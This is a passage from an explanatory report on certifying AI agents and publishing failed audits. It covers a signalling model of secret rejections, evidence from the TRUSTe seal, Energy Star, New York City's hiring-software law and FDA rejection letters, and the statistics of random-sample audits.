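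A basic certificate is worth less if many of its holders tried the demanding certifier first. Leave out the dangerous agents, let ρ be the share of the rest that are excellent, and let x be the share of sellers who try the demanding certifier first. If rejections never leak out, the share of excellent agents among those with a basic certificate is

(1 − x)ρ ÷ [(1 − x) + x(1 − ρ)].

If half of all agents are excellent and no seller tries the demanding certifier, half of the agents with only a basic certificate are excellent. If half of the sellers try it, that share falls to a third, and if all of them do, it falls to zero. This stigma of a second-tier certificate reinforces itself, because sellers have more reason to try for the better certificate as the basic one loses value.

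#### How publication can leave buyers knowing less

Suppose that half of the agents are excellent and the rest are adequate, and that buyers will pay £100 for an excellent agent, £40 for an adequate one and £70 for one that is equally likely to be either. Audits are free, but a rejection delays the sale and costs the seller a tenth of the eventual price.

1. Imagine that every seller goes straight to the basic certifier. There is no stigma, and each agent sells for £70.
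2. If rejections are secret, one seller can do better by trying the demanding certifier first. Half the time the agent sells for £100. The other half, the seller gets a basic certificate a little late and receives £63. The average is £81.50.
3. Every other seller notices the same opportunity and does the same.
4. Buyers realise that every agent with a basic certificate has been rejected, and they pay only £40 for it. A rejected seller now gets £36 after the delay, so the average falls to £68. No seller can escape by going straight to the basic certifier, because buyers would take its agent for a reject and pay £40.
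5. Now the government makes certifiers publish rejections. Trying the demanding certifier first is still worth £68 on average. But buyers can see which sellers went straight to the basic certifier, and they pay £70 for those agents. The sellers all go back to doing that.

Publication saves sellers an average of £2 each by ending the delays they suffered under secrecy. But under secrecy, buyers could tell which agents were excellent and which were only adequate. After publication, no seller risks a rejection, so there are none to read about, and buyers know only that every agent is either excellent or adequate.

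Publication doesn't always have this effect. Suppose some banks buy only excellent agents and will pay £120 for one. Trying the demanding certifier first is then worth £78 even if rejections are public, so sellers keep doing it. Buyers learn nothing new, because they already knew that every basic certificate followed a rejection.

Less informed buyers are not always worse off, either. Farhi and colleagues also consider a market with keen and lukewarm buyers, where the seller must charge everyone the same price. If a product has a good reputation, the seller sets a price that the lukewarm buyers will pay, and the keen ones get a bargain. If its reputation is poor, the seller charges the most that the keen buyers will pay. Publication gives every product the same average reputation. Buyers gain if that average is good enough to bring the price down for everyone, and lose if it isn't.

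#### Three reasons for secrecy

Certifiers in the model hide rejections mainly because their customers, the sellers, want them to. In the example, sellers would get £68 from a demanding certifier that published rejections and £70 elsewhere, so none would apply to it even if it charged nothing. The certifiers wouldn't agree to all publish rejections, because as a group they would become less attractive to sellers. In 2009 the College Board began letting students choose which SAT scores some colleges would see, and critics asked whether it was trying to keep up with the rival ACT, which already allowed this.

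A demanding certifier with little competition has a further reason to keep rejections secret. Products it rejects then go to the basic certifier with no record of the failure, which lowers the value of every basic certificate and makes the demanding one more attractive. With secret rejections, the certifier in the example could charge up to £11.50 for an audit.

The last reason applies when some sellers are more confident of passing than others. Publishing failures harms the less confident sellers most, so it lowers what they will pay for an audit by more. Secrecy therefore narrows the gap between what the two groups will pay, and a certifier that charges everyone the same fee can collect more of that money.

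In Farhi and colleagues' model, rejections stay secret because sellers choose the certifier, and charging buyers for the certificate wouldn't change this. Colleges, by contrast, decide which admissions tests they accept, which is probably why tests such as the SAT traditionally revealed earlier attempts. Similarly, a large customer for AI agents that insisted on a particular certifier might be able to see failed audits that a customer who only paid for the audit would not.

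### How well the model fits AI agents

Parts of the model fit agent certification well. Operators choose their certifiers, rejections rarely become public, and a failed audit delays sales. Self-certification and outside certification also resemble the model's two tiers.

The model's biggest problem is that it assumes a product's quality is fixed, so a rejection counts against the product permanently. But an operator can repair an agent within weeks, and in the 1,000-agent example the repairs determined whether an agent that passed on the second try was a good choice. If a registry shows the repair alongside the failure, buyers have less reason to avoid the agent, and the operator has less reason to fear the audit.

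When Farhi and colleagues extend the model to let sellers invest in quality before they apply, publication looks worse. Sellers who go straight to the basic certifier gain nothing from being excellent, so they put in less effort. But in that extension, effort affects only whether a product is excellent or adequate. It doesn't change the chance that the product is dangerous, which is the main risk a safety standard is meant to address.

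The audits in the basic model also make no mistakes. A seller would get the same answer from the same kind of certifier every time, so nobody retries and no unsound product gets through by luck. That rules out the kind of certification shopping that makes hidden failures harmful in the 1,000-agent example. Another extension includes quick certifiers that do make mistakes, but they all wrongly approve the same products, so there is again no benefit in trying several. Farhi and colleagues mention a different model, by Skreta and Veldkamp, in which sellers do shop for ratings and buyers are naive. In that model, selective disclosure matters more when certifiers make more mistakes. AI agents are hard to test and don't behave the same way every time, so their certifiers probably make a lot of mistakes.

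The buyers in Farhi and colleagues' model know that failed attempts can be hidden, and they pay only £40 for a basic certificate when it is worth no more. Farhi and colleagues acknowledge that the case for compulsory publication would be stronger if buyers were naive, and the experiments suggest that many buyers are at least partly naive.

In one respect, publishing failed attempts could do more harm with agents than it does in the model. In the model, a seller who avoids the demanding certifier must still satisfy the basic one, which catches every dangerous product. An operator who avoids an outside audit can instead certify its own agent, without that safeguard.

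Publication can also discourage operators who have started testing from continuing. Herresthal (2020), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, models somebody who can test a product several times before a decision maker with stricter standards approves or rejects it. If the decision maker can see every test, the tester may stop early, even when another test would have helped them both. In a later version about whether to withdraw a product that may be unsafe, Herresthal (2022) finds conditions under which both sides do better when testing is hidden. Similarly, an operator whose agent has just passed a public audit might not test for a suspected fault, since another test could only harm its record.

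The effect of publication therefore depends heavily on how many operators still apply. In the earlier example, half of the 1,000 self-certified agents go through one audit. If failures become public and the same operators still apply, the certified agents are as good as before, and buyers can also tell the 190 failures from the 500 unaudited agents. If publicity deters every operator from applying, buyers know only that 60% of the 1,000 self-certified agents are sound, and they can't tell which ones.

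## How reliable has self-certification been when nobody published the failures?

In the example of 1,000 agents, buyers know that 60% of the self-certified ones are sound. Buyers rarely have such a figure for real schemes, because nobody checks a fair sample of their members. Outsiders have tested a few schemes that relied largely on companies' own word, with discouraging results. Websites with TRUSTe's privacy seal were about twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. The US government's Energy Star programme approved 15 of 20 fake products. New York City found one problem in 32 companies' published audits of their hiring software, while state auditors found at least 17. Auditing 40 randomly chosen self-certified AI agents and publishing every result would give buyers a rough but usable failure rate.

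### TRUSTe's privacy seal

TRUSTe sold a seal that websites displayed to show that they handled personal data responsibly. It reviewed applicants, so this wasn't pure self-certification, but it tended to rely on their self-assessments. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's member list with safety ratings for about half a million popular websites. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically visited websites, entered a different email address in each form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware.

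| Websites | Number rated | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the privacy seal of a rival, BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Untrustworthy websites were 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to have TRUSTe's seal. The seal therefore multiplied the odds that a website was trustworthy by about 0.45, whereas a pass in the 1,000-agent example multiplied the odds that an agent was sound by 4.5. Nearly 95% of the certified websites were trustworthy, but a visitor who favoured websites with the seal did slightly worse than one who ignored it.

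The gap remained when Edelman controlled for websites' popularity and type. It shrank but did not disappear when he looked only at websites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

A seal is most useful to a website that visitors have reason to doubt. A famous retailer gains little from one, but Maxmoolah, a certified website that offered "free" gifts, had much more to gain, since giving it an email address led to 485 emails a week. If a seal is easy to get, many websites like that will apply. TRUSTe also charged members up to $7,999 a year, so it lost money by turning applicants away.

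Edelman suggests that visitors were slow to learn to ignore the seal. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies, and later applicants benefited from the reputation those companies had given the seal. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. The 5.4% in the table is higher, apparently because it covers only members among the popular websites. Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, so the trend is less certain than the comparison in the table.

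TRUSTe rarely gave visitors a reason to doubt the sites it certified. It revoked two certificates in its first ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it received starting in January 2003 required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants never earned the seal and that every certified website had to make changes first. It added that two of the four companies Edelman had singled out were no longer members and that a third had never been certified. Its best objection was that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. TRUSTe's rules allowed some practices that SiteAdvisor penalised, such as sending hundreds of emails a week, and Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. His figures therefore show that the seal was a poor guide to what visitors cared about, but not that 5.4% of members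 broke TRUSTe's rules.

TRUSTe's reply also raises a problem for publishing first-audit failures. If every member had to change something before certification, then strictly speaking every member failed its first check. A registry that recorded only "failed first check" would have given the same entry to a company that had to reword its privacy policy and one that installed spyware.

BBBOnLine did more checking of its own, and Edelman considers its seal mildly informative. The evidence is thin because it rests on three untrustworthy websites. The difference from uncertified websites isn't statistically significant, and among websites with downloads or forms the estimated difference is reversed. BBBOnLine also struggled with a backlog of applications and had issued only 631 certificates when it closed the privacy scheme to new applicants.

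TRUSTe later got into trouble over checks it had promised but not carried out. In November 2014, the US consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013, while telling the public on its website that every member was reviewed each year. TRUSTe (2014) said that the skipped reviews involved clients on multi-year contracts and made up less than 10% of the total. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FTC Settles with Certification Organization*. The following March, the FTC (2015) approved a final order that bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies companies.

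If TRUSTe's account is right, more than 90% of the reviews took place. But visitors couldn't tell which members had missed theirs, because the seal looked the same either way. A public date for each member's last review would have exposed the missed reviews years earlier.

### Energy Star's fake products

Energy Star is the US government's label for products that use less energy. By 2010 it had been running for 18 years, and *Energy Star program is under fire* (Waters, 2010) reports that more than 40,000 products from over 2,400 manufacturers had carried it. About $300 million in federal funds was also tied to the label through state rebates for efficient products, according to *Energy Star Program* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress.

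Between June 2009 and March 2010, GAO investigators tested the Energy Star label by setting up four fake companies, signing them up as Energy Star partners and submitting 20 products that did not exist, as Government Executive's *Energy Star program comes under attack* (2010) describes. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two and never answered about the other three, as Los Angeles Times' *Phony products get U.S. energy-efficiency label* reports. One approved product was a "room air cleaner" whose picture showed an electric space heater with a feather duster and strips of fly paper stuck to it. Real companies asked to buy two of the fake products.

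The main reason was that Energy Star did not verify the energy savings that manufacturers reported. GAO's Greg Kutz told Good Morning America that for many products the label was "a self-certification process".

The test measured how easily a false claim got through. If a scheme approves every sound product and 75% of unsound ones, its approval multiplies the odds that a product is sound by only 1.33. A product with a 60% chance of being sound would have a 67% chance once approved. In the 1,000-agent example, an audit that passed only 20% of unsound agents raised that chance from 60% to 87%.

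The test did not measure how many manufacturers were lying, because GAO had invented all 20 products. Perhaps nearly all of the 40,000 real products deserved the label, because most manufacturers were honest or feared what a competitor's tests might find. To find out, somebody would have had to buy a random sample of labelled products and measure them.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened the scheme soon afterwards. From 2011, it required manufacturers to have products tested in a recognised laboratory and certified by an independent body before using the label. Certifiers also retest some models already on sale, and the EPA publishes lists of the products it disqualifies.

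Those lists are an improvement for a shopper checking a particular fridge. But readers can't calculate a failure rate from a list of failures unless they also know how many products were tested and how the testers chose them. Fifty disqualified models would be alarming out of 100 picked at random, but reassuring out of 5,000. If the testers had gone after models they already suspected, we could infer little about the rest. The lists also cover only products that lost the label after receiving it, so a product that fails before certification, as Fellgate's agent did in April, doesn't appear.

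### New York City's hiring software law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. Since July 2023, employers that use such software have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also post a summary of the results on their own websites and notify candidates (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). But employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and the city keeps no central collection of the audits.

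The central number in an audit is the impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply even if the ratio it publishes is very low. However, it might then face a discrimination case under other laws, and the ratio on its website could be used as evidence.

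In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers during the law's first months. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates.

That doesn't mean that the other 373 employers broke the law. A missing audit could mean that:

- the employer used no such software
- it used some but had never heard of the law
- it had decided that the law didn't apply
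- it was still looking for an auditor
- it had an audit and chose to keep it private
- the students couldn't find the page

The law covers only software that replaces a human decision or carries more weight than any other factor. Two employers could use the same product and only the one that relies on it more heavily would need an audit. Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they can't tell how many of the others needed an audit. *Null Compliance* takes its name from this problem.

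Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad ratios may have decided that the law didn't cover them. A job seeker who looked only at the published audits couldn't tell which explanation was right.

#### The Comptroller's audit

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In June 2025 its then commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the department wasn't expert in AI, had received few complaints and took an "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

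The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. In two years the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. The Comptroller's staff found one likely reason for the low number when they called the city's hotline with test complaints. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Bre Timko and Dave Schmidt, describes one caller who was told to complain to the employer.

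The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how employers posted the results.

The Comptroller called the 17 violations potential, and the department has not agreed to investigate them fully. One company could also account for several of them, so the count doesn't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The 32 companies weren't selected at random. Timko and Schmidt explain that they came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had identified them because they had posted audits. They had therefore made at least some effort to comply.

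The gap between one and 17 still matters to any registry that plans to publish failures, because a published failure rate depends on how thoroughly the checkers look. If the department had published its own review, readers would have seen 31 clean results out of 32 and concluded that audits posted by employers were almost always in order.

#### Enforcement now

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, review bias audits more thoroughly and ask for demonstrations of the software. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

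Sources disagree on whether the law permits such a process. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that proactive enforcement was allowed but rarely used.

The department has since become more aggressive in general. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Sam Levine. Levine has been commissioner since early this year and previously led consumer protection at the FTC. WilmerHale advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. A City Council bill from May would create an AI office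 with an online complaint portal, according to Hoodline.

Most violations will probably never lead to a complaint, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software rejected them, let alone whether the employer should have had it audited. A portal would still be better than a hotline that loses three calls in four.

### Promises with no way to check them

Outsiders have the same difficulty with voluntary promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made eight commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The companies averaged 17% on protecting their model weights (the files that would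 let a thief run the models), and 11 scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Some companies may have excellent security that they prefer not to describe, and the companies had not promised to publish proof, apart from one commitment on public reporting. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include a way for the public to verify them.

Australia required most federal agencies to publish a statement on how they use AI by February 2025. About six months after the deadline, Bello y Villarino, Sinclair and Weatherall (2025), in *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI*, looked for statements from 224 agencies. They easily found 29, and a deeper search turned up links to 101, or about 45%. The true compliance rate is probably higher, because some of the 224 were only encouraged to publish and some may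 share a statement. The policy had no penalties and no central register, so university researchers had to compile a list that the government could have kept.

### What 40 random audits would show

Edelman could compare certified and uncertified websites because SiteAdvisor's software could visit any website without permission. Auditors of AI agents usually need the operator's help, so operators have to agree to audits in advance. Suppose that a registry lists 1,000 self-certified agents, like a larger version of the BASIS Directory, and works as follows:

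1. Every operator agrees to a possible audit as a condition of being listed.
2. An outside body draws 40 agents by lottery and publishes their names before testing starts, so that nobody can quietly drop an awkward case.
3. Auditors run the same tests on all 40 at short notice, before the operators can make special preparations.
4. The registry publishes all 40 results, including the passes.

If 14 agents fail, the failure rate in the sample is 35%. The rate among all 1,000 could be somewhat higher or lower, because a different draw would have picked different agents. A standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples:

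[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the failure rate in the sample (0.35), n is the number of agents audited (40), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives a range of about 22% to 50%.

That is a wide range, but it rules out a lot. A reader who thought that self-certified agents nearly always met the standard would have to give up that belief, and so would one who thought that most of them were frauds. More audits would narrow it:

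| Agents audited | Failures | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 14 | 22% to 50% |
| 100 | 35 | 26% to 45% |
| 400 | 140 | 30% to 40% |

The precision depends almost entirely on the number of audits. Forty audits would give nearly as precise an estimate for 10,000 agents as for 1,000, so a large registry could afford the audits more easily than a small one.

Change is hard to detect in small samples. If eight of 40 agents failed the following year, the rate would have dropped from 35% to 20%, but a drop that size could easily be due to chance. The registry would need several years of results, or larger samples, to show that operators were improving.

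The failure rate also depends on the audit's own mistakes. The audit in the 1,000-agent example failed 80% of unsound agents and 10% of sound ones. With those error rates, a 35% failure rate implies that about 36% of agents are unsound, and the interval widens to roughly 17% to 58%. A careless auditor, like the city reviewers who found one problem in 32 companies' audits, could report a very low failure rate however many agents were unsound. The registry should therefore publish the tests along with the results.

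A buyer would still not know whether a particular agent among the 960 unaudited ones was sound, but could start from the 35% failure rate and adjust it after looking at the agent's tools, limits and operator. A registry could provide that rate by reporting "14 of 40" without naming the 14. Naming them would help anyone about to buy one of those agents, and it would give operators more reason to worry about a random audit. An operator with a 4% chance of being drawn might not bother to test its agent properly if failing led only to a private letter.

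### Why volunteers and complaints give the wrong figure

Suppose 350 of the 1,000 self-certified agents would fail an audit. A random sample of 40 would include about 14 of them. Now suppose the registry audits only volunteers, and that 40% of operators with passing agents volunteer, compared with 10% of those with failing agents. Or suppose it audits only agents that attract complaints, and that these include 2% of the passing agents and 20% of the failing ones. These percentages are invented, but the direction of each difference is plausible.

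| How the registry chooses agents | Audited agents that pass | Audited agents that fail | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 places | 26 | 14 | 35% |
| Volunteers | 260 | 35 | 12% |
| Complaints | 13 | 70 | 84% |

All three rows describe the same 1,000 agents, but self-certification would look trustworthy if judged by the volunteers and fraudulent if judged by the complaints.

Auditing more volunteers doesn't fix this. The 295 audits in the second row cost more than seven times as much as the lottery and produce a 95% interval of about 9% to 16%, which is much narrower but doesn't include the true figure of 35%. The formula accounts for random sampling error, but not for operators choosing whether to take part.

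To correct the 12% for good operators being more likely to volunteer, a statistician would need to know how agents whose operators didn't volunteer would have done, and the registry has no results for them. AIUC-1's applicants are volunteers too, so even a full set of first-round results would be weak evidence about other operators' agents.

Complaints can overstate or understate the problem. In the table they overstate it, because customers complain more about bad agents. At TRUSTe, thousands of complaints led to no required changes, and in New York only two complaints arrived in two years. Anyone who read those numbers as failure rates would have thought both schemes worked almost perfectly. The number of complaints depends on whether people notice the harm, know whom to tell, and get through.

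A lottery can also go wrong if operators can refuse. If ten of the 40 agents dropped out and nine of the remaining 30 failed, the failure rate among those tested would be 30%. The rate for all 40 could be anywhere from 22.5% to 47.5%, depending on how many of the ten would have failed, even before allowing for the luck of the draw. The registry should publish the refusals too, and remove those agents from the list.

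## What happened when other fields published failures?

A registry that audits 40 agents by lottery and promises to publish every result must still decide when to publish each failure. Older schemes in other fields differ in their timing. The US drug regulator long kept rejections secret unless the drug later won approval, but now posts many within days or weeks. New York inspects a restaurant twice before a bad grade goes on its door. American audit firms get twelve months to fix weaknesses in their quality control, and the public learns of a weakness only if the firm doesn't fix it.

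The drug scheme is the clearest evidence that secrecy misleads people. When the regulator kept its rejection letters private, companies disclosed only 14% of the reasons in them. The evidence that publication makes people safer is weaker. A famous study credited restaurant grades in Los Angeles with a 20% fall in hospital admissions, but a reanalysis found the same effect in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading.

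| Scheme | When does a failure become public? | What can the failing party do first? |
|---|---|---|
| US drug applications | Since September 2025, soon after the decision, with interruptions | Announce the rejection in its own words |
| Restaurants in Los Angeles | At once, in the window | Nothing |
| Restaurants in New York | The first score appears online; the grade on the door depends on a second inspection | Clean up before the inspector returns |
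| US audit firms | Faults in particular audits appear with the inspection report; faults in the firm's quality control appear only if they remain after twelve months | Repair the quality control |

### Drug rejections in the United States

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the agency finishes its review and can't approve the application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter, in which it lists each deficiency and may recommend ways to fix it. According to the FDA, most letters concern safety and efficacy, manufacturing, or whether a copy of a drug works in the body like the original.

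The letter is a rejection, though often not a final one. The company can do more work and apply again, as Fellgate did after its first audit. The difference is that nobody can buy the drug in the meantime, so the rejection protects patients even if the public never hears about it. Keeping it secret mainly hurts investors, patients deciding whether to join a trial, and other developers who might repeat the same mistake.

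#### What companies left out

For years, the public usually had only the company's account of an FDA rejection. FDA researchers, who had access to the rejection letters, compared 61 of them with the companies' accounts (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015, *BMJ*).

| What the FDA told the company | How often the company made it public |
|---|---|
| Any reason for the rejection | 93 of 687 reasons (14%) |
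| That it needed a new clinical trial for safety or efficacy | 19 of 32 letters (59%) |
| That more patients had died among those taking the drug | 1 of 7 letters |

In 11 cases the company issued no press release at all.

The 14% figure somewhat exaggerates the deception. The letters contained about 11 reasons each, so a press release that explained the main problem but skipped ten lesser ones would score only 9%. The omissions in the other two rows are harder to excuse. A new clinical trial can take years, so an investor would want to know about it, and extra deaths are about as serious as a finding can be.

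Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* reports that in 2010, before the study, an FDA task force proposed publishing the letters, but the agency dropped the idea after companies objected that they contained confidential business information. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, supported publication at his confirmation hearing but decided against it in office. He said afterwards that the obstacle was the staff time needed to black out trade secrets, not the industry's objections.

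#### From old letters to new ones

On 10 July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters from 2020 to 2024, all for drugs it later approved. Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Shifting Stance on Public Disclosure* notes that much of this material was already public, because the agency often posted its review documents after approving a drug. The main improvement was a single database that anyone could search.

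The July batch also included only companies that eventually succeeded, so readers couldn't learn how often a rejected drug fails for good. (Energy Star's lists of disqualified products have the opposite gap, since they include only products that passed first.) A registry would have the same problem as the July batch if it published a failed first audit only after the agent had passed a later one.

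The FDA went much further on 4 September 2025. It released 89 letters for pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters promptly. It also said it would name the companies, redact their trade secrets, and, when it approved a drug, release all earlier letters about that drug. Readers could then see a drug's failures as they happened and follow its record through to approval.

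The FDA's promise to publish rejection letters promptly soon drew a legal objection. Under 21 CFR 314.430, the agency doesn't reveal that an application exists before approving it, unless its existence is already public. Publishing a rejection letter reveals the application. In *FDA to publish CRLs ‘promptly’ as drugs are rejected* (Eglovitch, 2025), Rachel Turow, a lawyer at Skadden, said the policy strayed far enough from the regulations to invite a lawsuit.

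The objection is weaker for the many companies that announce their applications. It is strongest for companies that have told nobody they applied, but without publication, the public would never hear about their rejections.

In June 2026 Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued that publishing letters for unapproved drugs also violates the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make and change rules. According to the headline of RAPS's *Expert* coverage of her talk, immediate publication may hinder discussion between the FDA and companies. Reviewers who know that investors will read a letter may write it more cautiously, giving the company less useful advice.

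#### The pause and the return

In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling, acting for an unnamed drug company, petitioned the FDA to involve companies more in the release process and to make sure it redacted all confidential information. The company wanted notice before publication so that it could contest the redactions. That wouldn't necessarily have required an end to prompt release, but the FDA stopped posting new letters.

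The FDA did not announce the pause, and Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported in July that recent rejections had no published letters. On 10 July, days after the government confirmed the pause, the FDA posted 14 letters. Fierce Biotech (2026) found that the oldest, for an injectable drug from Grace Therapeutics, was from 23 April, eleven weeks earlier. The newest was the third rejection of a cancer treatment from Hengrui Pharma and Elevar Therapeutics, which Hengrui announced on the day the letters were posted.

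While the pause lasted, readers couldn't tell from a missing letter whether the FDA had approved the drug, was still reviewing it, or had rejected it without posting the letter. The agency had promised to publish everything, so anyone who didn't know about the pause could easily have taken a missing letter as good news.

The FDA has also tried to strengthen the policy's legal basis. It has proposed a rule that would end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential, and in April its commissioner, Marty Makary, asked Congress for explicit authority to release information from the letters. RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* lists proactive release among the rules the agency planned for 2026. In October, the agency repeated its commitment to be as forthcoming as possible about why it rejects drugs in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026).

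#### Two rejections in November

Recent evidence conflicts on whether the FDA still publishes its rejection letters promptly. On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported signs of a second pause in publication. The next day the FDA rejected ivonescimab, Summit Therapeutics' lung cancer drug, and a week later deramiocel, Capricor Therapeutics' cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026) reported that both letters were on the agency's website by 2 December.

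So if there was a second pause, it was short or incomplete. But two letters about prominent drugs don't prove that the agency posts every rejection. If the agency now chooses which ones to post, readers again have to guess what a missing letter means.

Capricor's case also shows why the company's own account isn't enough. Capricor said that the FDA had found "clinical deficiencies" and judged its data insufficient to show that the treatment worked. *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026) reports that the agency, in a separate statement, accused the company of "serious data integrity violations" in its main study. The alleged violations included changes to the statistical plan after the fact and breaches of blinding, the practice of hiding who gets the real treatment.

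These are allegations, and the FDA has its own interest in defending an unpopular decision. Even so, a patient's family that read only the company's statement would have thought the evidence was weak, without learning that the FDA also considered it compromised. The FDA had already published Capricor's first rejection in the September 2025 batch, so the family could also have looked up what went wrong the first time.

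Makary, the policy's main champion, resigned in May, and his temporary replacement, Kyle Diamantas, submitted a resignation effective 4 December. Bascom and Cooper (2026) report in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* that Sara Brenner will replace him. Until the agency finishes its rule or Congress acts, a new commissioner could stop publication as quietly as the agency did in April.

#### How to make publication more reliable

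Gabriela Lenarczyk of the University of Copenhagen and her co-authors proposed several reforms in the *Journal of Law and the Biosciences*. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*, describes them:

- a fixed deadline for posting each letter, with a log of later updates
- common standards for redaction
- a short, neutral summary when redactions make a letter unreadable
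- a gradual release of older letters, starting with a pilot for prominent drugs

Under their redaction process, a company would mark the exact page and line it wanted to hide and explain why that text was a trade secret. The FDA would make the final decision. This would give the unnamed petitioner much of what it asked for without giving companies a veto.

The proposals borrow from the European Medicines Agency, which usually publishes an assessment or a question-and-answer document when it refuses a drug or a company withdraws one. The European documents are easier for outsiders to follow, but the American letters preserve the regulator's wording and detail. Attaching a neutral summary to the original letter would provide both benefits.

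The deadline may matter most. If the FDA had to post every letter within 30 days and always did, readers would know there had been no rejection if no letter appeared after 30 days. Without a deadline, they can't draw that conclusion, even when the agency is doing its best. Lenarczyk considers most of the changes a matter of workflow and staff, but Gottlieb said the demand on staff time had stopped the FDA before.

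#### What the drug scheme has shown

The numbers on drug rejections measure only how accurately the public was informed. They show how much companies left out when the rejection letters were secret and nobody could check. Researchers could now repeat the 2015 comparison with recent letters and press releases to see whether companies have become more open.

Hobbs advises companies to assume that investors will soon see the letter they are summarising, and Morgan Lewis warns that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, could compare the letter with the summary. Publication could plausibly change how companies write these summaries, but advice from a columnist and a law firm doesn't show whether it has. The hope that developers will learn from each other's failures and submit better applications is also plausible but unmeasured.

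Makary said publication would restore public trust. The FDA's two 2025 announcements gave no figures on trust before the change and no plan to measure it afterwards.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Researchers have measured behaviour much more thoroughly in restaurants. In January 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, a score in the 80s a B, and a score in the 70s a C. A restaurant that scored below 70 got a card showing its numerical score.

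In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie studied restaurant hygiene cards. They found that hygiene scores rose, restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California. Customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not fully explain the fall, so Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had become cleaner.

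The hospital figures were the most important part of the case because a patient's salmonella infection doesn't depend on an inspector's judgment. Inspectors award the scores, and they may become more generous once a low score can drive away a restaurant's customers.

#### The outbreak before the cards

Sixteen years later, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) retested the hospital result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They used more hospital data, improved the method, and collected figures on illnesses that doctors must report by law, but could not reproduce the 20% fall.

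The main problem was timing. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced its cards. Suppose that Los Angeles normally has 100 admissions a month and that an outbreak raises the number to 125, while the rest of the state stays at its usual level. When the outbreak ends, admissions in Los Angeles return to 100, a fall of 20%. If the county introduces grades at about the same time, a comparison with the rest of the state will credit the grades with the whole fall, even if they did nothing. (The admissions figures are invented.)

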